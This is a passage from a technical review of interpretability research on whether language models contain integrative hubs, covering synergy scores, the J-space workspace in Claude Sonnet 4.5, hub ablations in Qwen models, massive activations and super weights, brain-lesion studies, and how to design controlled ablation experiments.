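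Their account fits the idea of a hub between specialised modules. Identical parts can only be redundant, so synergy requires parts that do different things. The account also explains why damage to synergistic units might be harmful, since losing one source destroys all the information that depended on both, while redundant information survives in the other source. Noise in the redundant heads had a small effect, as this predicts. Riedl and Rosas also cite work on other artificial networks in which synergy increased as the networks learned more varied tasks, and in which tasks that required combining inputs depended on synergistic neurons.

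They make the stronger claim that the synergistic core is causally necessary for capabilities that require integration. The experiments show that the core matters for mathematics, but they don't compare tasks that require integration with tasks that don't. Rosas is an author of both papers, so this isn't an independent assessment.

### Limits of the synergy scores

An output vector's length doesn't capture its direction, so a head that writes "Paris" at one token and "Rome" at the next with equal strength appears unchanged. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and also say that they left out the MLPs, which contain a large share of a transformer's parameters.

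Averaging synergy over pairs can hide the units we are looking for, because a hub that joins two modules may well have strong synergy with only a few heads. Suppose one of 144 heads has 1 bit of synergy with a single partner and none with the other 142 heads. Its average is 0.007 bits, so it would rank below a head that has 0.01 bits of synergy with every partner.

Pairs also miss synergy among larger groups. If an output is 1 whenever an odd number of three fair bits are 1, any two bits tell us nothing about it, and only all three together do. Riedl and Rosas note that the full decomposition becomes intractable with six or more sources. One alternative they describe takes a summary V of the whole system, such as its total output, and compares how well V predicts its own future with how well the separate parts do:

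Ψ = I(V(t); V(t+1)) − Σ I(Xₖ(t); V(t+1))

If V records whether an odd number of three bits are 1, and its value persists while the individual bits change at random, then Ψ = 1 − 0 = 1. If V is instead a lasting signal that three units all copy, Ψ = 1 − 3 = −2. A positive score is evidence of synergy, but a negative score doesn't rule synergy out, because redundancy elsewhere in the system can outweigh it.

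It is also unclear which definition of redundancy the original study used to identify the core. Its methods section gives I_min, but Riedl and Rosas report that it used minimum mutual information. The two can give quite different amounts of synergy, as the example with three colours shows. Repeating the ranking with both would show whether they produce the same core.

Both definitions can also give synergy between unrelated units. Suppose two independent units are each on or off at random, and each stays in the same state for a whole response. Each gives 1 bit about their joint future, and together they give 2 bits. Both definitions count 1 bit as redundant, which leaves 1 bit of synergy. A definition that allows no redundancy between independent units would give no synergy here. This example uses ordinary PID with the pair's joint future as the target, which is one of the tests Riedl and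 Rosas recommend. ΦID also needs a definition of redundancy, so it may have a similar problem. An analyst could check for this by pairing one head's activity from one response with another head's activity from an unrelated response, because any synergy between them can't come from the heads working together.

Most importantly for a hub search, the study of the synergistic core does not identify specialised modules and show that the core joins them. The redundancy graph would be a good place to look for such modules, since it is more modular than the synergy graph. If its modules correspond to different functions, and the strongest synergy is between heads in different modules, the core would look much more like a set of integrative hubs.

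### Directions that many components read

A hub may consist of directions in the residual stream rather than a neuron, head or expert. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) presents evidence for such a hub. The paper, from Anthropic, is mainly about Claude Sonnet 4.5 and draws on global workspace theory, which holds that specialised processes in the brain work largely separately and that a shared workspace with limited capacity makes selected information available to all of them.

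To find such a workspace, the researchers developed the Jacobian lens. It estimates how a small change to the residual stream in one layer affects what the model may say, either immediately or later in the text. The steps are:

1. Calculate how much each coordinate of the final layer's stream would change if we slightly changed each coordinate of the stream in an earlier layer. The answers form a matrix, called a Jacobian.
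2. Average this matrix over token positions and over 1,000 texts.
3. Multiply the average by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final stream into a score for each token in its vocabulary.

The result is one direction per vocabulary token in each layer. The direction for "spider", for example, is the one that most raises the model's tendency to output "spider", averaged over many contexts. Averaging mostly cancels effects that depend on one particular text. Unlike single coordinates of the stream, the directions don't depend on the choice of axes.

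There are more of these directions than the stream has coordinates, so any state could be written as a mixture of them. Typically only about 25 are strongly active at once, so Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the states that a small number of directions can produce. The J-space accounts for no more than a tenth of the variance in the stream, and it seems to act as a workspace only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers.

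One experiment shows how the model uses the J-space. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers "8", and the direction for "spider" is active in its middle layers although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the J-space changed the answer to "6". Similar swaps worked for 70% of 50 questions of this kind.

The same representation can also serve several purposes. When the representation of "France" was replaced with that of "China", the model could give the answer for China to separate questions about the country's capital, language and continent. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded 76 times, or 101 times when applied at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

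### Measuring the broadcast

Gurnee and colleagues also checked the weights for signs that many components use the J-space. They took a direction from one layer, fed it alone into the next layer's MLP, and measured the length of the output. They divided this by the usual output length for a random direction to get the gain. The J-space directions had a gain of about 1 in the early layers. Their gain rose to roughly 10 in the workspace layers, then fell again near the end of the network. The directions that individual neurons write had a gain near 1 throughout.

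Gain measures the strength of an MLP's response, not how many neurons contribute to it. An output of length 10 could come from one neuron that responds very strongly, or from 100 neurons that each write a vector of length 1 at right angles to the others, since √100 = 10. Only the second would make the direction a hub. In a further analysis of connections to individual neurons, the researchers report that J-space directions connect more broadly as well as more strongly. They also acknowledge that feeding in one direction alone is artificial, because an MLP's response normally depends on everything else in the stream.

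The researchers measured how strongly each attention head passes on a direction and whether it preserves the direction's identity. For example, if a head receives the direction for "spider", its output should be closer to that direction than to the direction for any other word. They selected the top 1% of heads in the workspace layers on both measures combined. These heads did much better on J-space directions than the best heads for other sets of directions did on those sets. One of the other sets was a randomly rotated version of the J-space.

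Switching off these "broadcast heads" had a fairly specific effect:

| Measure | Broadcast heads off | Random heads in the same layers off |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the 25 most active J-space words that stayed in the top 25, in the most affected layers | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Positions where the most likely next token changed | 5% | 2% |

In another test, the researchers inserted a concept into the model's activity and asked the model what it noticed. The rate of correct reports fell from 0.54 to 0.09 without the broadcast heads, but didn't fall without the random heads.

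These heads are the most obvious hub candidates in the study because they are individual units. However, the researchers selected them for faithfully copying a direction from one token to another, which relays information rather than combining it.

### What the model loses without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space by removing the ten most active directions at each token over a range of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was already likely to output next, so that the removal would affect its internal reasoning rather than its ability to produce text. At the strongest setting, accuracy fell from near perfect to near zero on questions with an unstated intermediate step, like the one about the spider. Ordinary text prediction changed much less.

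Several other tasks were almost unaffected, including multiple-choice questions, judging the sentiment of a text, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and finding an answer in a passage. The model did much worse at analogies, summaries, translation, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets. On these tasks it fell well below Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. It did better on maths problems when it could write out its working, presumably because it could keep intermediate results in the text.

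A more targeted experiment used passages in Spanish. After the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so the information it used to write Spanish evidently didn't depend on the J-space.

These results come closer to the third condition for an integrative hub than the noise test on the synergistic core, because performance drops far more on some tasks than on others. But the model also did badly on TriviaQA, which mostly tests knowledge rather than the ability to combine information. MMLU, which also tests knowledge but offers a choice of answers, was unaffected. The J-space may therefore be needed for producing an answer from memory as well as for combining pieces of information. A stricter test would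 suppress the J-space and ask two separate questions: which animal spins webs, and how many legs a spider has. If the model could still answer both but not the combined question, that would be good evidence that the J-space joins the two steps.

### A hub without dedicated units

Anthropic invited Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, to comment on the work. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they liken the broad connections of J-space directions to the long-range connections that their theory predicts in the brain. But they stress a major difference, which is that the J-space is "a subframe, not a dedicated population of units". Their theory predicts special workspace neurons with long fibres, concentrated in the prefrontal cortex and other association areas,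 whereas the J-space uses ordinary units that also carry everything else. They think physical constraints probably led brains to evolve dedicated cells.

A graph search over neurons or heads could therefore miss the J-space entirely, just as it could miss modules that are patterns across shared neurons. To find this kind of hub, an analyst would need to use directions as nodes, such as J-space directions or learned features, with edges to the components that write to and read from them.

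Patrick Butlin and three co-authors think the study demonstrates a set of widely accessible representations, but they question whether it shows a single workspace with shared machinery. Some representations might be useful for arithmetic and others for creative writing, with little connection between the two groups. Butlin and colleagues also point out that the Jacobian lens selects directions by their effect on the model's output. We should expect such directions to have large effects inside the model too, so their broad influence may partly result from the method.

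This objection applies mainly to the measurements of gain. Randomly rotating the J-space preserves the angles between its directions but not their effect on the output. A better comparison would use other directions with an equally large average effect on the final layer. The experiments on reasoning are less vulnerable to this objection. For 90 two-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues found the direction for the unspoken step without the lens, by averaging the model's activity over prompts that implied it. They then split this direction into parts inside and outside the J-space. The inside part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the much larger outside part. When they also held the J-space fixed, swapping the outside part changed the answer in only 6% of cases.

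Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B. He reports replicating the core claims, although several effects were weaker and the boundaries between layers less clear. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, which he says could be due to mistakes in the replication or to the weaker model. On two-step factual questions, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step, possibly because the questions were too easy. He is persuaded that models have some kind of working memory, but not by every detail of the analysis of its structure. He doesn't report repeating the broadcast measurements.

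Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as an imperfect approximation. It finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It also shows which concepts are active but not how they relate. If "spider", "legs" and "eight" are all active, we can't tell from the lens whether the model has connected them, which is a serious limitation when measuring whether information has been combined. They also say they have no evidence of clearly separate modules outside the J-space. A set of directions that many components read is a plausible hub, but without evidence of such modules we can't say what it connects.

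Both the J-space and the synergistic core are in the middle layers, and Gurnee and colleagues cite the core as partial evidence for a similar structure. It is less clear whether the two studies would pick out the same heads. A broadcast head copies information to later tokens, and because the same information is then available in more than one place, the head might well score as redundant rather than synergistic. Researchers could test this by calculating both studies' scores for every head in an open model. The lens is practical for this, since Nanda's replication needed only 25 short texts.

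## Testing hubs by ablation

To find out whether a hub matters more when several modules work together than when each works alone, an analyst has to disturb the hub and see what the network can no longer do. In the most dramatic result of this kind, Zheng and colleagues made five language models fail a test of general knowledge by zeroing 1% of the coordinates in one layer.

### Zeroing 1% of a layer

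In the correlation graphs of two small Qwen2.5 models, nearly 40 of the 50 coordinates with the highest average degree were hubs in every text. Each layer of the smaller model has 896 coordinates, so a coordinate chosen at random would be in the top 50 in about one text in 18. The researchers call the stable set a default network, after the connectivity pattern that persists in the human brain across tasks.

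Zheng and colleagues tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. In one middle layer of each, they set 1% of the coordinates to zero at every token, about 9 coordinates in the smallest model and 51 in the largest, and measured accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU. Zeroing random coordinates lowered accuracy by less than 1%, and zeroing the most active ones lowered it by at least 20%. Zeroing those with the highest degree lowered it by more, from 45.4% in the smallest model to 69.8% in the largest. They conclude that the models "actively utilize their underlying topological structure".

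The size of these falls is easier to judge from the scores that remained. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives about 25%. Qwen's technical report on the models (2024) gives their normal scores, which we can combine with the reported falls in two ways:

| Model | Published MMLU score (%) | Reported fall (%) | Score left if the fall is relative | Score left if the fall is in points |
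|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 47.5 | 45.4 | 25.9 | 2.1 |
| 1.5B | 60.9 | 57.5 | 25.9 | 3.4 |
| 3B | 65.6 | 61.6 | 25.2 | 4.0 |
| 7B | 74.2 | 66.6 | 24.8 | 7.6 |
| 14B | 79.7 | 69.8 | 24.1 | 9.9 |

The drops in score are almost certainly relative, because that reading puts all five models within one point of 25%. If they were percentage points, every model would do far worse than guessing. The starting scores in the experiment may have differed a little from the published ones, but another experiment in the same paper implies that the 1.5B model started between about 58% and 64%, which fits.

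So all five models ended up at chance level, about 25%, which a model would also score by answering "A" to every question. Scores fell more in larger models only because those models started with higher scores, so the larger drops don't show that hubs matter more in larger models.

This is good evidence that the models need these coordinates, but it isn't evidence of integration, because a model that has broken down completely does equally badly at everything. If it can no longer process the question, we can't tell whether its modules have also stopped exchanging information. Zheng and colleagues didn't look for modules in the graphs, and they say that modularity remains an open question. Their coordinates also depend on the choice of axes, so the hubs may not be natural parts of the model.

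Their experiments at the other end of the ranking are more informative about degree. Zeroing the 10% of coordinates with the lowest degree lowered the 1.5B model's accuracy by only 2.86%. Zeroing the lowest 25% lowered it by 11.73%, leaving it above 51%, compared with 30% after removing the same share by WANDA, a standard pruning method. Degree therefore seems to be related to the importance of ordinary coordinates as well as a few exceptional ones, which makes it useful for pruning regardless of what the hubs do.

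### Extreme activations

A coordinate can have a high degree and be indispensable without linking any modules, possibly because its activity is very large. In many language models, a few coordinates of the residual stream reach thousands of times the typical size at a few tokens, usually including the first. Sun, Chen and colleagues described these values in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). The values appear in an early layer and persist until near the end, so a middle layer contains them.

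Sun and colleagues set a few of these values to zero in a Llama 2 model, and it stopped working. Its performance barely changed when they instead fixed the same values at their average. The model needed the values to be large but not to vary, so they were very unlikely to be carrying information from one module to another.

Extreme values can also produce a high degree. Suppose a text has 400 tokens and every coordinate has independent noise with a variance of 1. At the first token, coordinate X jumps to 100, while many ordinary coordinates jump to 20. The jump adds about 100²/400 = 25 to the variance of X and 20²/400 = 1 to the variance of each ordinary coordinate. Their correlations are then:

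- X with an ordinary coordinate: (100 × 20/400)/√(26 × 2) ≈ 0.69
- two ordinary coordinates: (20 × 20/400)/2 = 0.5

With a threshold of 0.6, X has an edge to every ordinary coordinate, and the ordinary coordinates have no edges to each other. A single token has made X the biggest hub in the layer. The formula that Zheng and colleagues used includes the first token. The same thing would happen in every text, which could explain why the hubs are so stable.

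This might explain why zeroing by degree did more harm than zeroing by activity. One jump to 100 raises the average absolute activity of X over 400 tokens by only about 0.25, so a coordinate that is moderately active throughout the text could easily rank above it on that measure. The random control doesn't rule this out, because if 3 of the 5,120 coordinates in the 14B model are extreme, a random 1% has only about a 3% chance of including any of them.

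Zheng and colleagues cite Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) on "rogue dimensions", a few coordinates that dominate measures of similarity, as evidence that connections in neural networks are sparse. They don't discuss these dimensions as a possible cause of the hubs.

### Attention sinks and super weights

Extreme activations are closely tied to attention sinks. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to copy usually attends to the first token, which adds little to the residual stream. The extreme values help distinguish that token from the others. If an analyst zeroes them, attention may spread to other tokens, and the heads then copy irrelevant information. The damage would reach nearly every head in the later layers, as we might expect after losing a connector hub, even though the coordinate's only role would have been to limit what heads add when they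 have nothing useful to copy.

*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that deleting a single weight from an early MLP can leave a model unable to produce sensible text. This weight creates an extreme activation that later layers rely on. Restoring the activation repaired only part of the damage, so the weight must have other effects too. Since a single matrix entry is not a hub, severe damage from an ablation does not by itself show that the deleted component is one.

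More recent work extends these findings to groups of neurons. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) identifies "keystone neurons" in a wide range of open models. These neurons are highly active in every kind of task, and removing a very small set of them makes the model collapse. Qin (2026), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, reports that masking a sparse set of neurons in models with around 70 billion parameters reduced the models' scores on seven benchmarks to exactly zero.

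The damaged models scored exactly zero on benchmarks that included two multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, on which guessing would get some answers right. Presumably the models no longer produced answers that the scoring program could read. Qin takes the result as confirmation that the neurons control fundamental language processing. That is plausible, and it is a reason not to treat such a collapse as a failure of coordination. Another reason is that neither search required the neurons to link modules.

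### A shared driver

Many units may also correlate because they all follow the same signal. Token position is an obvious candidate, since some coordinates rise or fall steadily through a text. Suppose two units each add independent noise with a variance of 1 to a common signal with a variance of 4. Their covariance is 4 and each has a variance of 4 + 1 = 5, so their correlation is

4/5 = 0.8

If many units in a layer follow position, they all have a high degree, like the members of any large module, even though they don't interact. Once we subtract the position signal they share, the correlations disappear.

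Other shared signals could include punctuation, word frequency or the language of the text. Zheng and colleagues found that the average graphs for ten school and university subjects all correlated above 0.9 with each other. They interpret this as a strong default network. We would also expect this result if most of the correlations came from something that texts on law and physics have in common, such as having a beginning and an end.

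A shared driver explains a hub's high degree better than it explains the damage from removing the hub. But high degree and widespread damage could easily occur together, because a model that loses information about position will make mistakes on every subject.

These explanations predict different results, so an analyst can test them separately:

| Explanation | Diagnostic | Result that supports it |
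|---|---|---|
| Extreme activations | Leave out the first token, or correlate ranks instead of values; then fix the hub at its average | The hub loses its edges, and the model works normally with the fixed value |
| Attention sink | Zero the hub everywhere except at the tokens that attract the most attention | The damage largely disappears |
| Super weight | Find the weight that writes the hub's largest values and delete only that weight | The model collapses in the same way |
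| Token position | Compare many texts at the same position; then replace the hub's activity with its average for that position | The edges disappear, and the replacement does little harm |

More than one explanation may be right, since a super weight can create the extreme activation that marks an attention sink. If a hub keeps its edges in all these checks and the model still depends on the hub's normal variation, we have much better reason to study what it connects.

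### Brain lesions and modularity

Neuroscientists have faced the same question with much less control over the damage. In *Focal Brain Lesions to Critical Locations Cause Widespread Disruption* (2012), Gratton, Nomura and colleagues compared scans of 35 patients with localised damage from strokes, injuries or tumours. They first built a reference graph of 90 regions in four modules, using data from 24 healthy people. For each patient, they then averaged the damaged regions' participation coefficients and, separately, their within-module z-scores, giving more weight to regions that had lost more tissue.

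Patients with more damage to connectors had less modular brain networks (r = −0.41), while damage to hubs within modules had no clear relation to modularity (r = 0.14). Lesion size didn't explain the result. Connector damage also correlated with lower modularity in the hemisphere without a lesion (r = −0.44), so the effect wasn't due only to missing tissue. But the first correlation accounts for only about a sixth of the variance in modularity between patients, and it weakened to −0.28 with a different edge threshold.

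The direction of the effect is surprising, because deleting a connector from a graph removes edges between modules, which should make the graph more modular. In our twelve-head graph, deleting A1 raises Q from 0.52 to 0.57, while deleting the ordinary head A2 lowers it to 0.48. Sporns and colleagues had found a similar contrast in macaque cortex, where deleting connector hubs left the clusters further apart and deleting provincial hubs weakened the clusters themselves.

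Tao and Rapp (2021), in *Investigating the network consequences of focal brain lesions*, compared real and simulated damage. They studied 25 people who had survived a left-hemisphere stroke more than a year earlier. For each stroke, they deleted the destroyed regions from the graphs of ten healthy people, producing 250 simulated lesions.

| Correlation with modularity | Simulated lesions | Real lesions |
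|---|---|---|
| Damage to connectors | 0.41 | −0.37 |
| Damage to hubs within modules | −0.29 | −0.13 (not significant) |

The simulated lesions had the effects that theory predicts, but the patients again showed the opposite pattern for connectors. Simulated lesions in a second group of healthy people gave similar results. Tao and Rapp attribute the difference between patients and simulations to long-term reorganisation, in which the surviving regions change their connections. In support, they counted 44 connector hubs in the patients and 21 in the healthy group.

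Reorganisation is a reasonable explanation, but the study didn't follow patients over time. Some of the difference could have appeared immediately after the lesion, because a real lesion changes the activity of the surviving regions, whereas deleting a node leaves every other correlation in the graph unchanged. *Functional reorganisation and recovery following cortical lesions* did follow macaques over several weeks. After damage to one frontal lobe, performance and the connectivity between frontal regions both fell. After about eight weeks, performance had improved and the connectivity had largely returned. Reorganisation seems to have repaired the macaques' network, while in Tao and Rapp's account it makes the network less modular.

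The results also depend on how researchers process the recordings. Yuan and colleagues normally subtracted the average signal of the whole brain, which is another shared driver, before calculating correlations. When they left it in, only one of their three predictions of network properties from the pattern of damage remained significant.

The three studies of patients related damage to changes in brain networks rather than in behaviour. The University of Iowa's *Research may help inform prognosis and rehabilitation efforts* describes the most useful behavioural comparison, by Warren and colleagues. They compared 19 patients who had damage to regions linked with several brain systems with 11 who had damage to regions that merely had many connections. On average, patients in the larger group had significant impairments in nine areas of cognition. Comparing two kinds of hub is a better test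 than comparing hubs with random regions. But broad impairment alone isn't evidence of integration, because a blocked artery can also impair many functions without the artery integrating anything.

Ablation in a trained network can separate effects that are mixed together in patients. Deleting a node from a recorded graph shows the purely mathematical effect. Ablating the unit and rerunning the model without changing the weights shows the immediate effect on everything downstream. Training the damaged model further shows how it reorganises. Analysts should report which of these three effects they measured, because the brain studies suggest that the effects can be opposite.

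### Controls and replacement values

A test of integration has to separate a hub's position from everything else that makes it important. Random units are a poor control because most are less active and have fewer edges. Better controls come from the same layer as the candidate and have about the same degree and activation size, but their edges are mostly inside one module. If ablating the candidate does more harm than ablating its controls, then depth, number of edges and activity can't be the reason. Repeating the comparison with many sets of controls shows how much the effect varies between them.

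Matching fails when a candidate hub's activation is extreme. If it is a thousand times the normal size, there may be no comparable unit to use as a control, and the experiment then can't separate the effect of the hub's position in the graph from the effect of its activation size. The analyst should report that no match was found and leave the unit out rather than use the nearest available control.

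The replacement value matters as much as the choice of units. Suppose a unit's activity is usually between 49 and 51. Setting it to zero shifts the activity by about 50, far outside the range the later layers received in training. Setting it to its average, 50, removes just the small variation, which is the only part that can carry information about the text. If the model breaks when the unit is set to zero but not when it is set to its average, the model depends on the unit's average level.

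Replacing a unit's activity with its average can produce a value that never occurs, for example if the unit is always at either 0 or 10. Resampling avoids this by using the unit's activity from a different text, so that the size is normal but the content is wrong. Taking it from the same position in the other text preserves any information about position. For a group of hubs, taking all the values from the same token keeps the relations between the hubs, while taking each one from a different token breaks them.

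Resampling would also be a fairer test of the claim by Zheng and colleagues that models use the correlations. Zeroing a coordinate removes its activity along with its correlations, whereas resampling each hub separately keeps its usual range of activity and breaks only its relation to the text and the other coordinates.

### Graded doses

Ablating a unit completely may do so much harm that the comparison between tasks becomes useless. A gentler approach mixes the original activity a with the replacement r:

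new activity = (1 − λ) × a + λ × r

The analyst can raise λ from 0 to 1 in steps and see on which tasks performance drops first. The most informative values of λ are those at which performance has fallen but remains well above chance.

Two or three doses may be too few. Qin found that masking part of the critical set had little effect, while masking all of it caused a sudden collapse. An analyst could therefore see no effect at one dose and total failure at the next, and miss the range where tasks differ.

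Zheng and colleagues did test single coordinates at a range of fixed values, from −2 to 2. Changing one coordinate in layer 12 of the 0.5B model altered 3.57 times as many answers in science and mathematics as in social science. This is closer to the evidence we need than the collapse on MMLU, because the effect differs between subjects. However, the coordinate was an unusual case found by searching through many, so the ratio is probably too high. Repeating the measurement on new questions would correct for this, but the result would still be evidence of specialisation rather than integration.

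### Single-module and joint tasks

The tasks should include some that need only module A, some that need only module B, and some that need both. There should also be independent evidence for the modules, such as the within-domain and cross-domain ablations of Han and colleagues. *The LLM Language Network* instead applies the procedure neuroscientists use to locate language areas in the brain to find language-selective units in 18 models. Ablating these units severely damaged performance on language tasks, while ablating random units did not. The same procedure found units for reasoning and social tasks in only some of the models, so an analyst should check that both modules exist in the model being tested.

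Joint tasks tend to be harder than single-step tasks, so general damage can lower their scores more and look like a loss of integration. Suppose a joint question has two independent steps, and the model gets each step right 95% of the time. It answers 0.95² ≈ 90% of the questions correctly. If general damage lowers the accuracy of each step to 90%, the joint score falls to 0.9² = 81%. The single-step tasks lose 5 points and the joint task loses about 9, although no connection between modules has failed.

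To avoid this, all the tasks should have about the same accuracy before the ablation, the same answer format and the same number of steps. For example, the analyst should compare "How many apples does Ali expect to find?" with two-step sums and two-step questions about beliefs, not with "What is three plus two?"

Here is an invented result, with every task at 80% before the ablation and guessing at 25%:

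| Units ablated | Loss on single-module tasks (points) | Loss on joint tasks (points) | Extra loss on joint tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate hub | 4 | 25 | 21 |
| Matched controls | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Difference | 1 | 20 | 19 |

The specific effect of the hub is (25 − 4) − (5 − 3) = 19 points. Subtracting the single-module loss corrects for general damage, and subtracting the controls' extra loss corrects for joint tasks being more fragile. With 1,000 questions for each of the four scores, and treating the scores as independent, the standard error is about 2.8 points, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance. The joint score is still 55%, well above guessing.

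If ablating the same hub had instead reduced the score on every task to 25%, both kinds of task would have shown a 55-point drop, and the extra loss would have been zero. The MMLU results of Zheng and colleagues resemble this case. An extra loss of zero here wouldn't show that the hub has no role in integration, because we can't detect a difference between the two kinds of task when scores on both are at the level of guessing.

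A small effect can also be misleading if another unit does the same job, as with the two units in the card network that pass on the same answer. Candidates are therefore worth ablating in pairs, especially if they have edges to the same modules.

### Coupling between the modules

The task scores show that the network does worse on tasks that need both modules, but not that the modules have stopped influencing each other. To measure that influence, the analyst can replace module A's activity with its activity from another prompt and record how much module B changes. The analyst can then repeat the replacement while holding the hub at its original value, so that the hub can't pass on the change.

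Suppose changing module A changes module B by 10 units normally, by 4 with the hub held fixed, and by 9 with matched controls held fixed. Blocking the hub then removes 60% of A's influence on B, compared with 10% for the controls. The measurement has to exclude the hub from both modules. The ablation should also be weak enough that the model can still perform single-module tasks, because in a broken model the coupling between any two parts may change.

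Recalculating the modularity of the whole graph, as Gratton and colleagues did, is a useful addition to this test but can't replace it. Modularity could rise because the modules have separated or fall because each has become less organised, and the real and simulated strokes show that the direction is hard to predict.

Even a 19-point effect with a large loss of coupling doesn't show that the hub combines anything, because ablating a unit that only relays one module's output would give the same results. The analyst still needs to measure synergy to distinguish a hub that combines inputs from a relay.
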